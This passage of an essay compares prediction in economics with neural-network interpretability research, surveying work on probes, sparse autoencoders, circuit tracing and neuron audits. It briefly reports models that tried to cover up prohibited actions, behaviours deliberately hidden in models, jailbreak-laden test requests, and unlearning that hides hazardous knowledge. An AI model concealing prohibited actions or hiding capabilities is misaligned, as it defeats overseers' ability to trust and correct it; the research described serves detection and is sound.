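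A pattern prediction can be useful. If a city caps rents far below what tenants would pay, an economist can predict queues for flats and neglected repairs without knowing which buildings will decay. Hayek thought such knowledge was better suited to providing good conditions for growth, as a gardener does, than to shaping every detail, as a craftsman does.

Hayek insisted that his predictions could be proved false, although critics complain that vague predictions are hard to refute. He blamed lasting unemployment on wages and prices that were out of line with supply and demand, and said he would be wrong if, with a constant money supply, a general rise in wages did not cause unemployment. But he admitted that economists could not test the theory statistically, because nobody knows what the right wages and prices would be. If wages rose and unemployment did not, a defender could always say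 that wages had been too low before.

*Lesser Degrees of Explanation* adds that economists may lack part of the theory as well as the data, which would make their predictions even vaguer. On its reading of Hayek, a prediction is falsifiable if it rules out at least one possible event, which is a weak requirement. *Hypothetical Pattern Explanations in Economic Science* (Hands 2018) is more sympathetic and defends this kind of modelling for parts of economics that are as varied and complex as biology.

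One of Hayek's own predictions shows a different weakness. In 1974 he warned that unemployment would return once inflation stopped accelerating. When the American central bank forced inflation down in the early 1980s, unemployment rose to 10.8 per cent. Hayek was right, but the economists he was criticising also expected lower spending to reduce employment, so the result gave little reason to prefer his theory to theirs.

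### Exchange rates and the forecast of no change

Other economists did try to predict numbers. By the late 1970s they had several models of exchange rates, based on differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates, expected inflation and trade. In *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested three of these models on the dollar's rates against the German mark, the pound and the yen. They compared them with a random walk, which here means forecasting that today's rate will continue. None of the models did better than the random walk over periods of one to twelve months.

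Meese and Rogoff had even given the models an unfair advantage. Forecasting the exchange rate six months ahead requires values for interest rates and incomes at that date, and they supplied the actual later values. The models' errors therefore didn't come from bad forecasts of their inputs. Badly estimated coefficients weren't the only cause either, because the models also forecast poorly with a wide range of coefficients taken from theory and earlier studies.

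Engel, Mark and West (2008), in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think*, argue that even a correct model might forecast exchange rates no better than a random walk. If traders already take account of everything they expect to happen, only surprises will move the rate much, and nobody can forecast a surprise. This is a good reason not to reject a model for failing to beat a random walk, but a model that can't forecast still needs other evidence to support it. Engel and colleagues cite evidence that exchange rates respond to news about the economy as the models imply.

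More than forty years later, the models fit much better but still forecast only slightly better than a random walk. Engel and Wu (2024), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, fitted a standard model to monthly changes in the dollar since 1999, adding measures of financial stress and of demand for safe, easily sold assets. It explained between 24 and 38 per cent of the variance for seven currencies, but only about 10 per cent for the yen and the Swiss franc. It also beat the random walk in tests like those of Meese and Rogoff, but these tests use each month's actual data to account for that month's exchange rate, so the result is little help to somebody who has to trade before the data arrive.

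Filippou, Rapach and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Fundamentals and Short-Run Exchange Rate Prediction*, made true forecasts of exchange rates one month ahead. They used machine learning and 70 predictors, most of which let the effect of a variable such as inflation depend on world conditions. Across ten currencies between 1995 and 2020, the average squared error of their forecasts was 1.86 per cent lower than that of a no-change forecast. If the no-change forecast is typically wrong by 3 per cent, theirs would be wrong by about 2.97 per cent. They calculate that even this small improvement would have gained an investor the equivalent of two to four and a half percentage points a year. Aysun and Guldi (2026), in *Revisiting exchange rate predictability*, are less impressed by machine learning. Their methods beat a random walk at predicting changes in the rate, but only neural networks with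 a particular design reliably beat a simple statistical forecast from the currency's own past.

The model that Engel and Wu fitted to recent data did poorly on the 1970s and 1980s. They tentatively attribute its better performance on recent data to central banks, which began to respond to inflation more firmly and predictably. If they are right, the relation between inflation and the exchange rate depended on how the banks behaved and was not a fixed property of the economy.

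### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that this problem affects most statistical relations that governments use to choose policy. His best-known example was the Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to be higher when unemployment is lower. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had explained in the late 1960s why a government could not rely on it.

Suppose that, in some country,

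inflation = expected inflation + (5 − unemployment)

with everything in per cent. Firms raise prices and wages by as much as they expect others to, and by more when workers are scarce. For years inflation has stayed close to 2 per cent, and everyone expects 2 per cent. An economist who plots the data will find a good straight line:

inflation = 7 − unemployment

According to this line, the government can keep unemployment at 3 per cent for ever if it accepts 4 per cent inflation. The government tries to do this by spending more. After the first year, people expect the previous year's inflation to continue.

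| Year | Unemployment | Expected inflation | Inflation predicted by the line | Actual inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 8 |

The line works for one year, then fails. If the government holds inflation at 4 per cent, people come to expect it and unemployment goes back to 5 per cent, leaving the country with higher inflation and no extra jobs.

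Adding last year's inflation to the economist's equation would not solve the problem. While inflation was steady, a slightly high figure one year did not help predict the next year's, so people sensibly ignored it, and an equation fitted to the old data would give it no weight. People change how they form expectations when the policy changes, and data from before the change can't show what they will do afterwards.

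In 1975 American inflation averaged about 9 per cent and unemployment 8.5 per cent, a combination that a Phillips curve fitted to data from the early 1960s would have ruled out. This helped to persuade economists that Lucas was right, although oil prices had also soared. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard later looked for shifts in economic relations after October 1979, when the American central bank sharply tightened policy to reduce inflation. The relation between short-term and long-term interest rates changed substantially, but the Phillips curve showed little direct effect of the new policy until at least 1982. Economists could learn from the critique that a relation might break, but not which relations would break or how soon.

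A summary of past behaviour can also mislead when nobody has any expectations. In a house with a good thermostat, the boiler burns more gas on cold days and the rooms stay at 20 degrees. The winter's records would show no relation between gas use and room temperature. That summary would be accurate, but anyone who used it to predict the effect of turning off the gas would wrongly expect the rooms to stay warm.

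### Modelling the decisions

Lucas wanted economists to model what stays the same when policy changes, such as what people want and what they can afford. A structural model describes the decisions and constraints that generate the data, and economists can use it to work out what people would decide under new rules. Its predictions depend on its assumptions about those decisions, so it is valuable to check them against a trial that the modeller hasn't used.

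Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin carried out such a check in 2006. A Mexican programme called Progresa paid poor rural families if their children attended school. The government had randomly chosen 320 of 506 villages to receive the payments first. Todd and Wolpin fitted their model only to families who weren't yet receiving them. In the model, parents decide each year whether to have another child and whether each child will study, work or stay at home.

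No family in these data had received a school subsidy, but families differed in how much their children could earn. In later work, Todd and Wolpin use a simplified version of the argument to show why this variation is enough to predict a subsidy's effect. Suppose a family has 1,000 pesos a month, its child could earn 400, and the subsidy is 150.

| | Child studies | Child works |
|---|---|---|
| This family without the subsidy | 1,000 | 1,400 |
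| This family with the subsidy | 1,150 | 1,400 |
| An unsubsidised family with 1,150 pesos whose child could earn 250 | 1,150 | 1,400 |

The last two rows are the same. If the families have similar tastes, the first family should respond to the subsidy by doing what the other one already does. An economist can therefore compare families who face different wages to predict the effect of a payment that nobody has received.

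Todd and Wolpin reported that their predicted effects on school attendance tracked the effects measured in the trial. They predicted that children who were eligible throughout their school years would complete about half a year more schooling. The trial was too short to measure this directly, but T. Paul Schultz extrapolated from enrolment in the trial and estimated about two-thirds of a year. Todd and Wolpin also used the model to evaluate a payment schedule that the trial hadn't tested. Most children attended primary school anyway, and they calculated that moving money from the lower grades to the higher ones would increase schooling more at a similar cost.

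The weak point is the assumption that a peso of subsidy affects a family's decision as much as a peso of lost wages. Orazio Attanasio, Costas Meghir and Ana Santiago used data from both groups of villages to estimate the two responses separately, and found that families responded more strongly to the subsidy than to an equal change in a child's wage. A model that treats the two as the same can therefore predict the direction of the subsidy's effect correctly but misjudge its size.

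Daniel McFadden's forecast for BART, a railway in the San Francisco area, is another well-known test. In 1972, before most of the line opened, McFadden's team asked 771 commuters how they travelled and estimated how much they cared about cost, waiting and time on board. BART offered a new combination of these things, so the team could estimate who would choose it. They predicted that 6.3 per cent of commuters would use BART, while the official forecast was 15 per cent. The actual figure was 6.2 per cent, though a single forecast can be that close partly by luck.

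### Measuring only what the question needs

In 1953 Jacob Marschak pointed out that many policy questions can be answered without knowing every part of a structural model, an idea James Heckman later called Marschak's maxim. Marschak's example was a firm deciding how much to produce. If its tax rate will stay the same, the firm needs only its past figures for output and profit, but if the tax is about to change to a rate it has never paid, it has to know separately how its customers respond to prices and what production costs.

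Raj Chetty developed this idea in a 2009 paper on "sufficient statistics", which are a few measurable quantities that settle a question whatever the rest of the model looks like. The oldest example concerns the waste caused by a small tax. Some people stop buying the product, so they lose its benefit and the government collects nothing from them. The loss is

loss = ½ × t² × (fall in sales for each unit of tax)

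where t is the tax on each item. Suppose a town's cinemas charge £10, which is also what it costs to provide a seat, and sell 100,000 tickets a year. A tax of £1 raises the price to £11, and sales fall to 90,000. The loss is

½ × 1² × 10,000 = £5,000

The formula works because people who bought at £10 but not at £11 must value a ticket at between £10 and £11. If their values are evenly spread, the average is £10.50, so the 10,000 unsold tickets would have been worth an average of 50p more than they cost. Filmgoers lose £95,000 and the government collects £90,000, so the tax wastes £5,000. A tax of £2 would waste four times as much, £20,000, if sales kept falling at the same rate.

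We can predict the loss without a full model, which would have to cover who goes to the cinema, how much they earn and what else they might do in the evening. The loss is £5,000 whether 10,000 people who used to go once a year have stopped or every regular goes a tenth less often. Degeneracy made the lobster's stomach hard to explain, but it doesn't affect this prediction, because every arrangement that produces the same response also produces the same loss.

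But an economist needs some theory to know which response to measure. American shops normally add sales tax at the till. Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft put labels in one supermarket showing prices with the tax included, and sales of the labelled products fell by about 8 per cent, even though the tax hadn't changed. Shoppers had evidently been overlooking part of the tax. Someone who keeps buying a product because they haven't noticed the tax may not think it is worth the full price, so the simple formula no longer applies.

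The formula also assumes that nothing else is taxed. If people who give up the cinema spend the money on heavily taxed beer, the government gets some of its revenue back. And the response to a £1 tax may be a poor guide to the response to an £8 tax, which may be impossible to predict without a model.

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, apply similar reasoning to the Lucas critique. In the family of models they study, people respond to the interest rates they expect, whether those rates come from a rule or a one-off decision. An economist can therefore imitate a new rule by adding together surprises under the old one, including announcements about future rates. If the economist has measured how the economy responds to each kind of surprise, they can predict the new rule's effect without knowing the rest of the model.

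This result is striking because it answers Lucas with the kind of historical evidence he distrusted. It holds only if the responses are proportional to the surprises, and it would fail if a new rule also changed how people interpret the news. It also requires measurements for very many kinds of announcement, and only some of these can be obtained from historical data. In slides from 2026, Wolf reserves structural models for extrapolating to the rest.

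### Trials, natural experiments and their limits

A randomised trial needs even less theory. Researchers assign the treatment at random, so the two groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. LaLonde's comparison groups lacked this similarity. In a trial, the difference between the groups' results estimates the average effect. The Progresa trial showed that payments increased enrolment without showing how parents decided. It couldn't show how the effect varied between individual children, because nobody can observe the same child both with and without the payments.

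Sometimes chance does the assigning without a researcher. During the Vietnam War the United States used a lottery of birthdays to decide which young men to call up. Joshua Angrist used it to estimate how military service affected later earnings. Among white men born in 1950, those with birthdays called up by the lottery were about 16 percentage points more likely to have served, and in 1981 they earned about $440 less on average. If the lottery affected earnings only through service, the average loss for the men who served because of it was

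440 / 0.16 = $2,750

That condition may not hold, because some men stayed at university to avoid the draft, and the extra education may have raised their pay. The estimate also does not cover volunteers, who would have served whatever their birthday.

A sound result may not hold on a larger scale. Bruno Crépon and colleagues studied a French scheme that helped young graduates look for jobs. In each of 235 local labour markets, they randomly chose what share of job seekers to help, from none to all. Those who received help were more likely to find a stable job within eight months. But part of their gain came from taking jobs that unhelped job seekers would otherwise have found, especially where jobs were scarce, and the scheme did very little good overall. An ordinary trial in one town would have overstated the benefit, because the unhelped job seekers would have been its control group and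 their losses would have widened the gap between the two groups.

Results can also fail to carry over when a different organisation runs the programme. A trial in western Kenya had found that pupils learned more when schools hired an extra teacher on a short-term contract. The government planned to hire 18,000 such teachers. Tessa Bold and colleagues tested the idea in 192 schools across the country, choosing at random whether a charity or the government would run it. Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations where the charity, World Vision, hired the teachers, but didn't rise where the government hired them on the same written terms.

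Differences between the teachers explained little of this. Bold and colleagues' data pointed to delays and opposition from the teachers' union, and suggested that teachers interpreted the same contract differently depending on who offered it. A short contract presumably makes people work harder only if they believe it might not be renewed. Someone who understood this about why the first trial worked could have asked the government's new teachers whether they expected to keep their jobs, without needing a model of Kenya's schools.

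## Evidence from trained neural networks

Economists often predict the effect of one policy without explaining most of the economy, and some AI researchers want to treat neural networks similarly. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that nobody is likely to explain large networks from their neurons and circuits. They were replying to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had written a month earlier that an "MRI for AI" might be possible within five to ten years.

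### The case against looking for mechanisms

Hendrycks and Hiscott claim that neural networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts joined by many weak connections. Scientists rarely explain such systems from their smallest parts. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule of air, and psychologists don't add up the contribution of every neuron to explain what someone did. Hendrycks and Hiscott say it is only an assumption that an AI system reasons in steps a person could grasp.

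They also note that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that somebody can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. They suggest that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably replace the model with something far smaller. They quote the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved the problem long ago.

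A short explanation might still cover the ordinary cases. But much of a network's complexity handles cases that no simple rule gets right, and Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that these cases are often dangerous.

Their last argument is that the methods have a poor record. Some programs highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network, but the highlights from one such method barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, then responded to quite different sentences in another collection of text. A DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-weight model that did one task, and those parts performed worse when the researchers slightly changed the task's format.

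The essay, which AI Frontiers published in May 2025, recommends studying patterns of activity across many units, an approach called representation engineering. In a simple version, researchers record a network's activity while it gives honest answers and again while it gives dishonest ones, then calculate

v = (average activity when honest) − (average activity when dishonest)

Activity far along the direction v suggests that the network's answer is honest, and adding some of v to the activity tends to make its answers more honest. Neither step requires knowing what any single neuron does. Hendrycks and Hiscott say such methods have made models more honest and harder to attack.

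The comparison with weather is weaker than it looks, because climate models do describe a larger-scale mechanism. They don't contain molecules, but they calculate how differences in pressure move air. Biologists have also found mechanisms for the worm's touch reflex and the fly's feeding, though both animals are complex systems. The arguments from size and from counting apply to an account of everything a network can do. A short account of one behavior, such as how a fly responds to sugar, is useful even though it doesn't describe the whole animal.

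The worry that short explanations miss rare cases is more serious. Sparse autoencoders mostly missed the rare features that researchers had planted as a test. A short summary of typical behaviour will miss rare cases, but a short description of the procedure that produces the behaviour may show where that procedure goes wrong.

### Strategies from biology and standards for people

The philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook draw the opposite lesson from biology in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024). They complain that most attempts to explain AI deal with one output or one part at a time and never show how the trained system works as a whole. They want AI researchers to do what life scientists do and combine observation, intervention and decomposition to work out how a system is organised. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in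 Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and argue that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand.

Results from biology only partly support Kästner and Crook's strategy, which worked for the fly's feeding circuit but not for much of what Ölveczky studied in the cortex. Nobody can tell in advance which case a given behaviour of a language model will resemble.

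Other philosophers question whether anyone should demand such explanations. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people hold algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than human decision-makers. A judge gives reasons for a sentence without having to identify the neurons that produced it. Hendrycks and Hiscott give the example of a driver who can't say why they chose one parking space over the one next to it.

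This is a fair complaint about some laws and policies, but it doesn't show whether a network can be explained. There are also reasons to treat people and networks differently. People have much more experience with how other people go wrong than with how networks do. A company may also run the same network for millions of users at once, so its mistakes can affect far more people than those of a judge in one courtroom.

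### DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders were the leading method for finding concepts inside language models when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether the method was useful. In March 2025 they reported on a task with clear right answers, deciding whether a user's request to a chat model was harmful.

To make the task hard, the researchers included some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are extra text meant to trick the model into helping. Other requests contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as counting its words. The researchers trained their detectors on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with tricks that were not in the training requests.

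The rival method was a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the network's activity. The probes were nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector that used the single best feature from a sparse autoencoder couldn't fit the training examples. A detector that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probes on the new tricks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

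The researchers also trained probes on the autoencoder's copy of the activity, and these did worse on the new tricks than probes trained on the original activity. The copy had probably lost some of the relevant information. The team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders and wrote that it was unclear whether a model has any set of "true concepts" to find.

The autoencoders' one success was to reveal that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team corrected this before the main comparison. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simpler methods could also spot problems of this kind.

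These results support Hendrycks and Hiscott's practical advice, since a linear probe detects a pattern across many units, much like their direction v. The results are weaker evidence that networks have no legible parts. "Harmful intent" may be a human concept that combines many of the network's concepts. If so, even a perfect list of the network's concepts would contain no single feature for it. A probe trained on labeled examples can find a useful combination of features without showing which features are in it.

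### Tracing circuits in Claude

A more ambitious paper from Anthropic, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. In this work, published the same month, Jack Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, built from 30 million features that are mostly inactive at any moment. They then drew a graph for each prompt showing which active features influenced which others, and how strongly these influenced the answer.

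When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This supports the account that the model first identifies the state and then its capital, because a model that had memorised a link from Dallas to Austin would have no intermediate step to replace.

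To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to work out that the last digit was 5. When asked how it had done the sum, it produced the textbook explanation, which involves carrying the one. So tracing the computation can reveal a procedure that the model's own explanation leaves out.

Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. They chose the prompts themselves, and "satisfying" was their own judgement, so the figure doesn't mean they understood a quarter of what Claude does. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) note in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that the graphs don't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do. They add that the connections between features are too noisy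 to give one clean diagram of the whole model, so researchers need a new graph for each prompt. Collecting more of these graphs might never produce a compact description of Claude.

### Networks with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code, aiming to make them easier to explain from the start. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

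The researchers then gave the networks 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with the rest of the network fixed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Removing only that circuit from the full network badly damaged performance on the task.

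The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, where a node is a neuron or one of the channels through which parts of the network exchange numbers. Near the start of the network, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The network then writes a double mark if the value is positive and a single mark otherwise. This short description reproduces the behaviour almost perfectly.

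Another circuit controls whether the network closes a list with one bracket or two. In Python, a list inside another list needs two. The circuit measures the proportion of the text so far that consists of opening brackets, and the network writes two closing brackets if that proportion is high enough. Suppose the cut-off is 7 per cent. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens make 10 per cent, so the network correctly writes two closing brackets. But if there are 100 tokens, the proportion falls to 2 per cent and the network wrongly writes one.

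Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and then found it in the full network. They also predicted that stray opening brackets in an earlier comment would make the network write two brackets after a simple list, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake with long lists. This is direct evidence against the claim that a short explanation must miss rare cases, because the researchers used one to find them.

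*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights in these sparse models can be explained one by one, which is not true of ordinary networks.

For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the network larger improves both, but a sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of equal ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping networks easy to interpret beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas leading models have many billions of weights. They don't expect sparse networks ever to match the best ordinary ones.

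Even the small circuits become harder to read as tasks get more complicated. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time to explain. The parts used for quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 such connections. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may do complicated tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

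Researchers also tried to use sparse networks to study ordinary ones. They trained the two together, along with translators that convert one network's activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse network's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one, and translated that change into the ordinary network's activity, the ordinary network became much more likely to write a single mark. A second test on a different task had a smaller effect. The approach could show whether the two networks work in the same way, but two examples are too few to tell.

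### What single neurons do

Several studies in late 2026 suggested that ordinary networks are easier to interpret than most researchers had thought. Researchers had largely given up on interpreting individual neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small language model for interpretability, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14.

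In October 2026, Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the problem lay mostly in poor tools and older network designs. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and Cammarata calls each sign a pole. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood.

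Many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated inputs began with a single function that broadened during training. One neuron at first detected the letters "iy". It came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Somebody who saw only the neuron after training might conclude that it had two unrelated functions.

The 90 per cent figure depends on judgement, as Cammarata acknowledges. Someone has to decide what counts as one job and how weak a response to include. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and an auditor could count these responses as one job or three.

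Tigges, Kowal and colleagues ran more formal tests on another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). This model divides most of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only some of the groups for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the active experts' neurons raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9 per cent.

AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Another AI system used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would respond to a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time. This test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. A description as broad as "places in America" might pass for a neuron that responds to Colorado. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong responses with ones predicted from the description. This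 repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied how neurons affect a model's output rather than what activates them. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activity, to the list that the model keeps for the current token. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for a question about the author of John's Gospel. The two subjects look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John".

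In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons stood for concepts related to the fact. Knowledge can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be readable.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* describes practical uses of single neurons. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model.

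These findings may be compatible with the poor results for sparse autoencoders. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests that features overlap in the list of numbers a network computes for each token, which has limited room, but not in the neurons. If so, individual neurons could be easy to interpret even if the numbers passed between them are hard to untangle.

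The results may also depend on which text the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for tests on jailbreaks, nonsense and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. This seems sensible, because people want explanations mainly for untested situations. FourCastNet's forecasts also looked fine until researchers tested it on hurricanes stronger than any in its training data.

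### From readable neurons to a short account

Even if every neuron had one clear function, a large model would have a great many functions to describe. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's test of weak neurons on 23 models. For each model, it measured how many neurons had to stay on for a typical token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models.

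| | Smallest model (270 million weights) | Largest model (27 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of neurons needed | 37.9% | 21.5% |
| Number of neurons needed | about 14,000 | about 286,000 |

The number rose twentyfold even though the share fell. Describing each of the 286,000 neurons in 15 words would take more than four million words for a single token, about seven times the length of *War and Peace*. The number also rose in the other three families, where the smallest increase was 1.4-fold.

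This calculation overstates how hard it is to explain a single behaviour. The test kept the most active neurons, whether or not they mattered to a particular behaviour, and far fewer may determine whether a model closes a quotation mark. But the calculation does show why a dictionary of neurons is not a compact description of a model.

A dictionary also leaves out how the neurons work together. Engineers explain a microprocessor through its adders, registers and decoders rather than its individual transistors. Nobody yet has a similar set of intermediate parts for a language model.

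Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, may have found one part of such a description. They report that a language model has a small set of internal representations that it can put into words and use for flexible reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. They could change these representations and observe the effect on the model's reasoning. Describing this small set could take much less space than describing all the neurons, but it would leave the automatic processing unexplained.

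Two leading teams have stopped making complete explanations their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team used to aim at fully understanding a model's mechanisms. It now prioritizes work that could improve safety within about 18 months, and descriptions of models at other levels of abstraction.

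Hendrycks and Hiscott could reasonably see these decisions as support for their advice, but neither team has stopped looking inside networks. Lindsey says Anthropic needs to do this more urgently because newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, and some models have tried to cover up prohibited actions.

### Short laws of training

Many physicists and mathematicians support Lillicrap and Kording's proposal to explain how networks learn. Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that a theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, is beginning to emerge. They want it to predict averages and totals, as the theory of gases does, without describing most details of the finished network.

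Their best-known example is the scaling law. When researchers train larger versions of the same kind of network, the loss follows a simple formula:

loss = (C₀ / C)^α

Here C is the amount of computing, and C₀ and α are constants that researchers measure. Similar formulas hold for the amount of data and the number of weights. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that α was about 0.05 for language models, so ten times as much computing reduced the loss by about 11 per cent. Nobody can yet reliably calculate α without training networks to measure it.

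Researchers understand another law better. It concerns the learning rate η, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Suppose a network has one weight w and its loss is ½sw², a valley whose steepness depends on s. The slope at w is sw, so one training step changes the weight to

w − ηsw = (1 − ηs)w

If η is 0.1 and s is 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, and the weight swings back and forth as it settles at the bottom. If s is 25, each step multiplies w by −1.5, and the swings grow. They grow whenever s is above 2/η, which is 20 here.

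Jeremy Cohen and colleagues measured the corresponding steepness in real networks trained on all their data at every step. It rose to about 2/η during training and stayed there, so one short formula describes a regularity in a system with many weights. The simple valley explains why 2/η is the limit, but not why training continues successfully. In a real network, the growing swings also push the weights towards flatter regions, which makes the swings shrink again.

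Theories of this kind already have practical uses. For example, engineers can find a good learning rate on a small network and use it on a much larger one if they scale the network's settings correctly.

But these laws don't answer the questions interpretability researchers usually ask. The scaling law predicts a model's average error on text, and two models with the same average can make different mistakes. Simon and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They compare their theory to physics and interpretability to biology, and expect each to help the other.

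Simon and colleagues cite evidence that networks with different designs develop similar internal representations, even when one is trained on pictures and another on text, and that the similarity increases as the networks get better at their tasks. If this is right, an explanation of one network might partly apply to others. Simon and colleagues caution, however, that the apparent similarity depends on how researchers measure it.

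### How networks differ from natural systems

Neural networks are in some ways easier to study than brains, cells and economies, because researchers can read every weight and the activity of every unit. Simon and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to understanding them is complexity, because nothing about the network is hidden.

Researchers have complete data on trained neural networks. The lessons from the worm's wiring, gene networks and Hayek's markets therefore apply to them less strongly, because researchers in those cases lacked much of the data they needed. The microprocessor lesson is not weakened, because Jonas and Kording also had complete data.

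Researchers can also rerun the same network with a single change, such as removing one neuron. LaLonde's economists struggled because they couldn't observe the same man with and without job training. Researchers studying a network don't have to average over different individuals, and the network doesn't recover between experiments as a songbird does. The results may still apply only to the network they tested, just as a lesion can affect two lobsters differently.

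Repeating an experiment exactly takes some care. For the *Neuron Persona Library*, experimenters strongly increased and decreased the activity of each of the 442,368 neurons in one language model and asked it "Who are you?" Under the strongest changes, about a third of the replies changed when the computer processed the same question alongside different ones, probably because it added numbers in a different order and rounded them differently. Engineers can prevent this, but the model then runs more slowly.

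Even perfect repetition leaves too many combinations to test, since this model has nearly 98 billion pairs of neurons.

The most unusual advantage of studying neural networks is that people can retrain them to be simpler. Neuroscientists can't raise an animal with only a thousandth of the usual neural connections and ask it to do the same tasks. Training can reward a network for being easy to explain, a requirement brains never had to meet as they evolved. Held envied biologists for having bacteria and fruit flies to study, and sparse networks could play a similar role for language models. Retraining also weakens the results about how hard it is to find circuits, because those results concern worst-case networks, and engineers can choose to build ones that are easier to analyze.

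A network retrained to be simpler is a different network, and it may do the same task in another way. Retraining can also make a network look simpler or safer than it is. Shone and Dunlap tested methods that train a model to forget hazardous knowledge and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.
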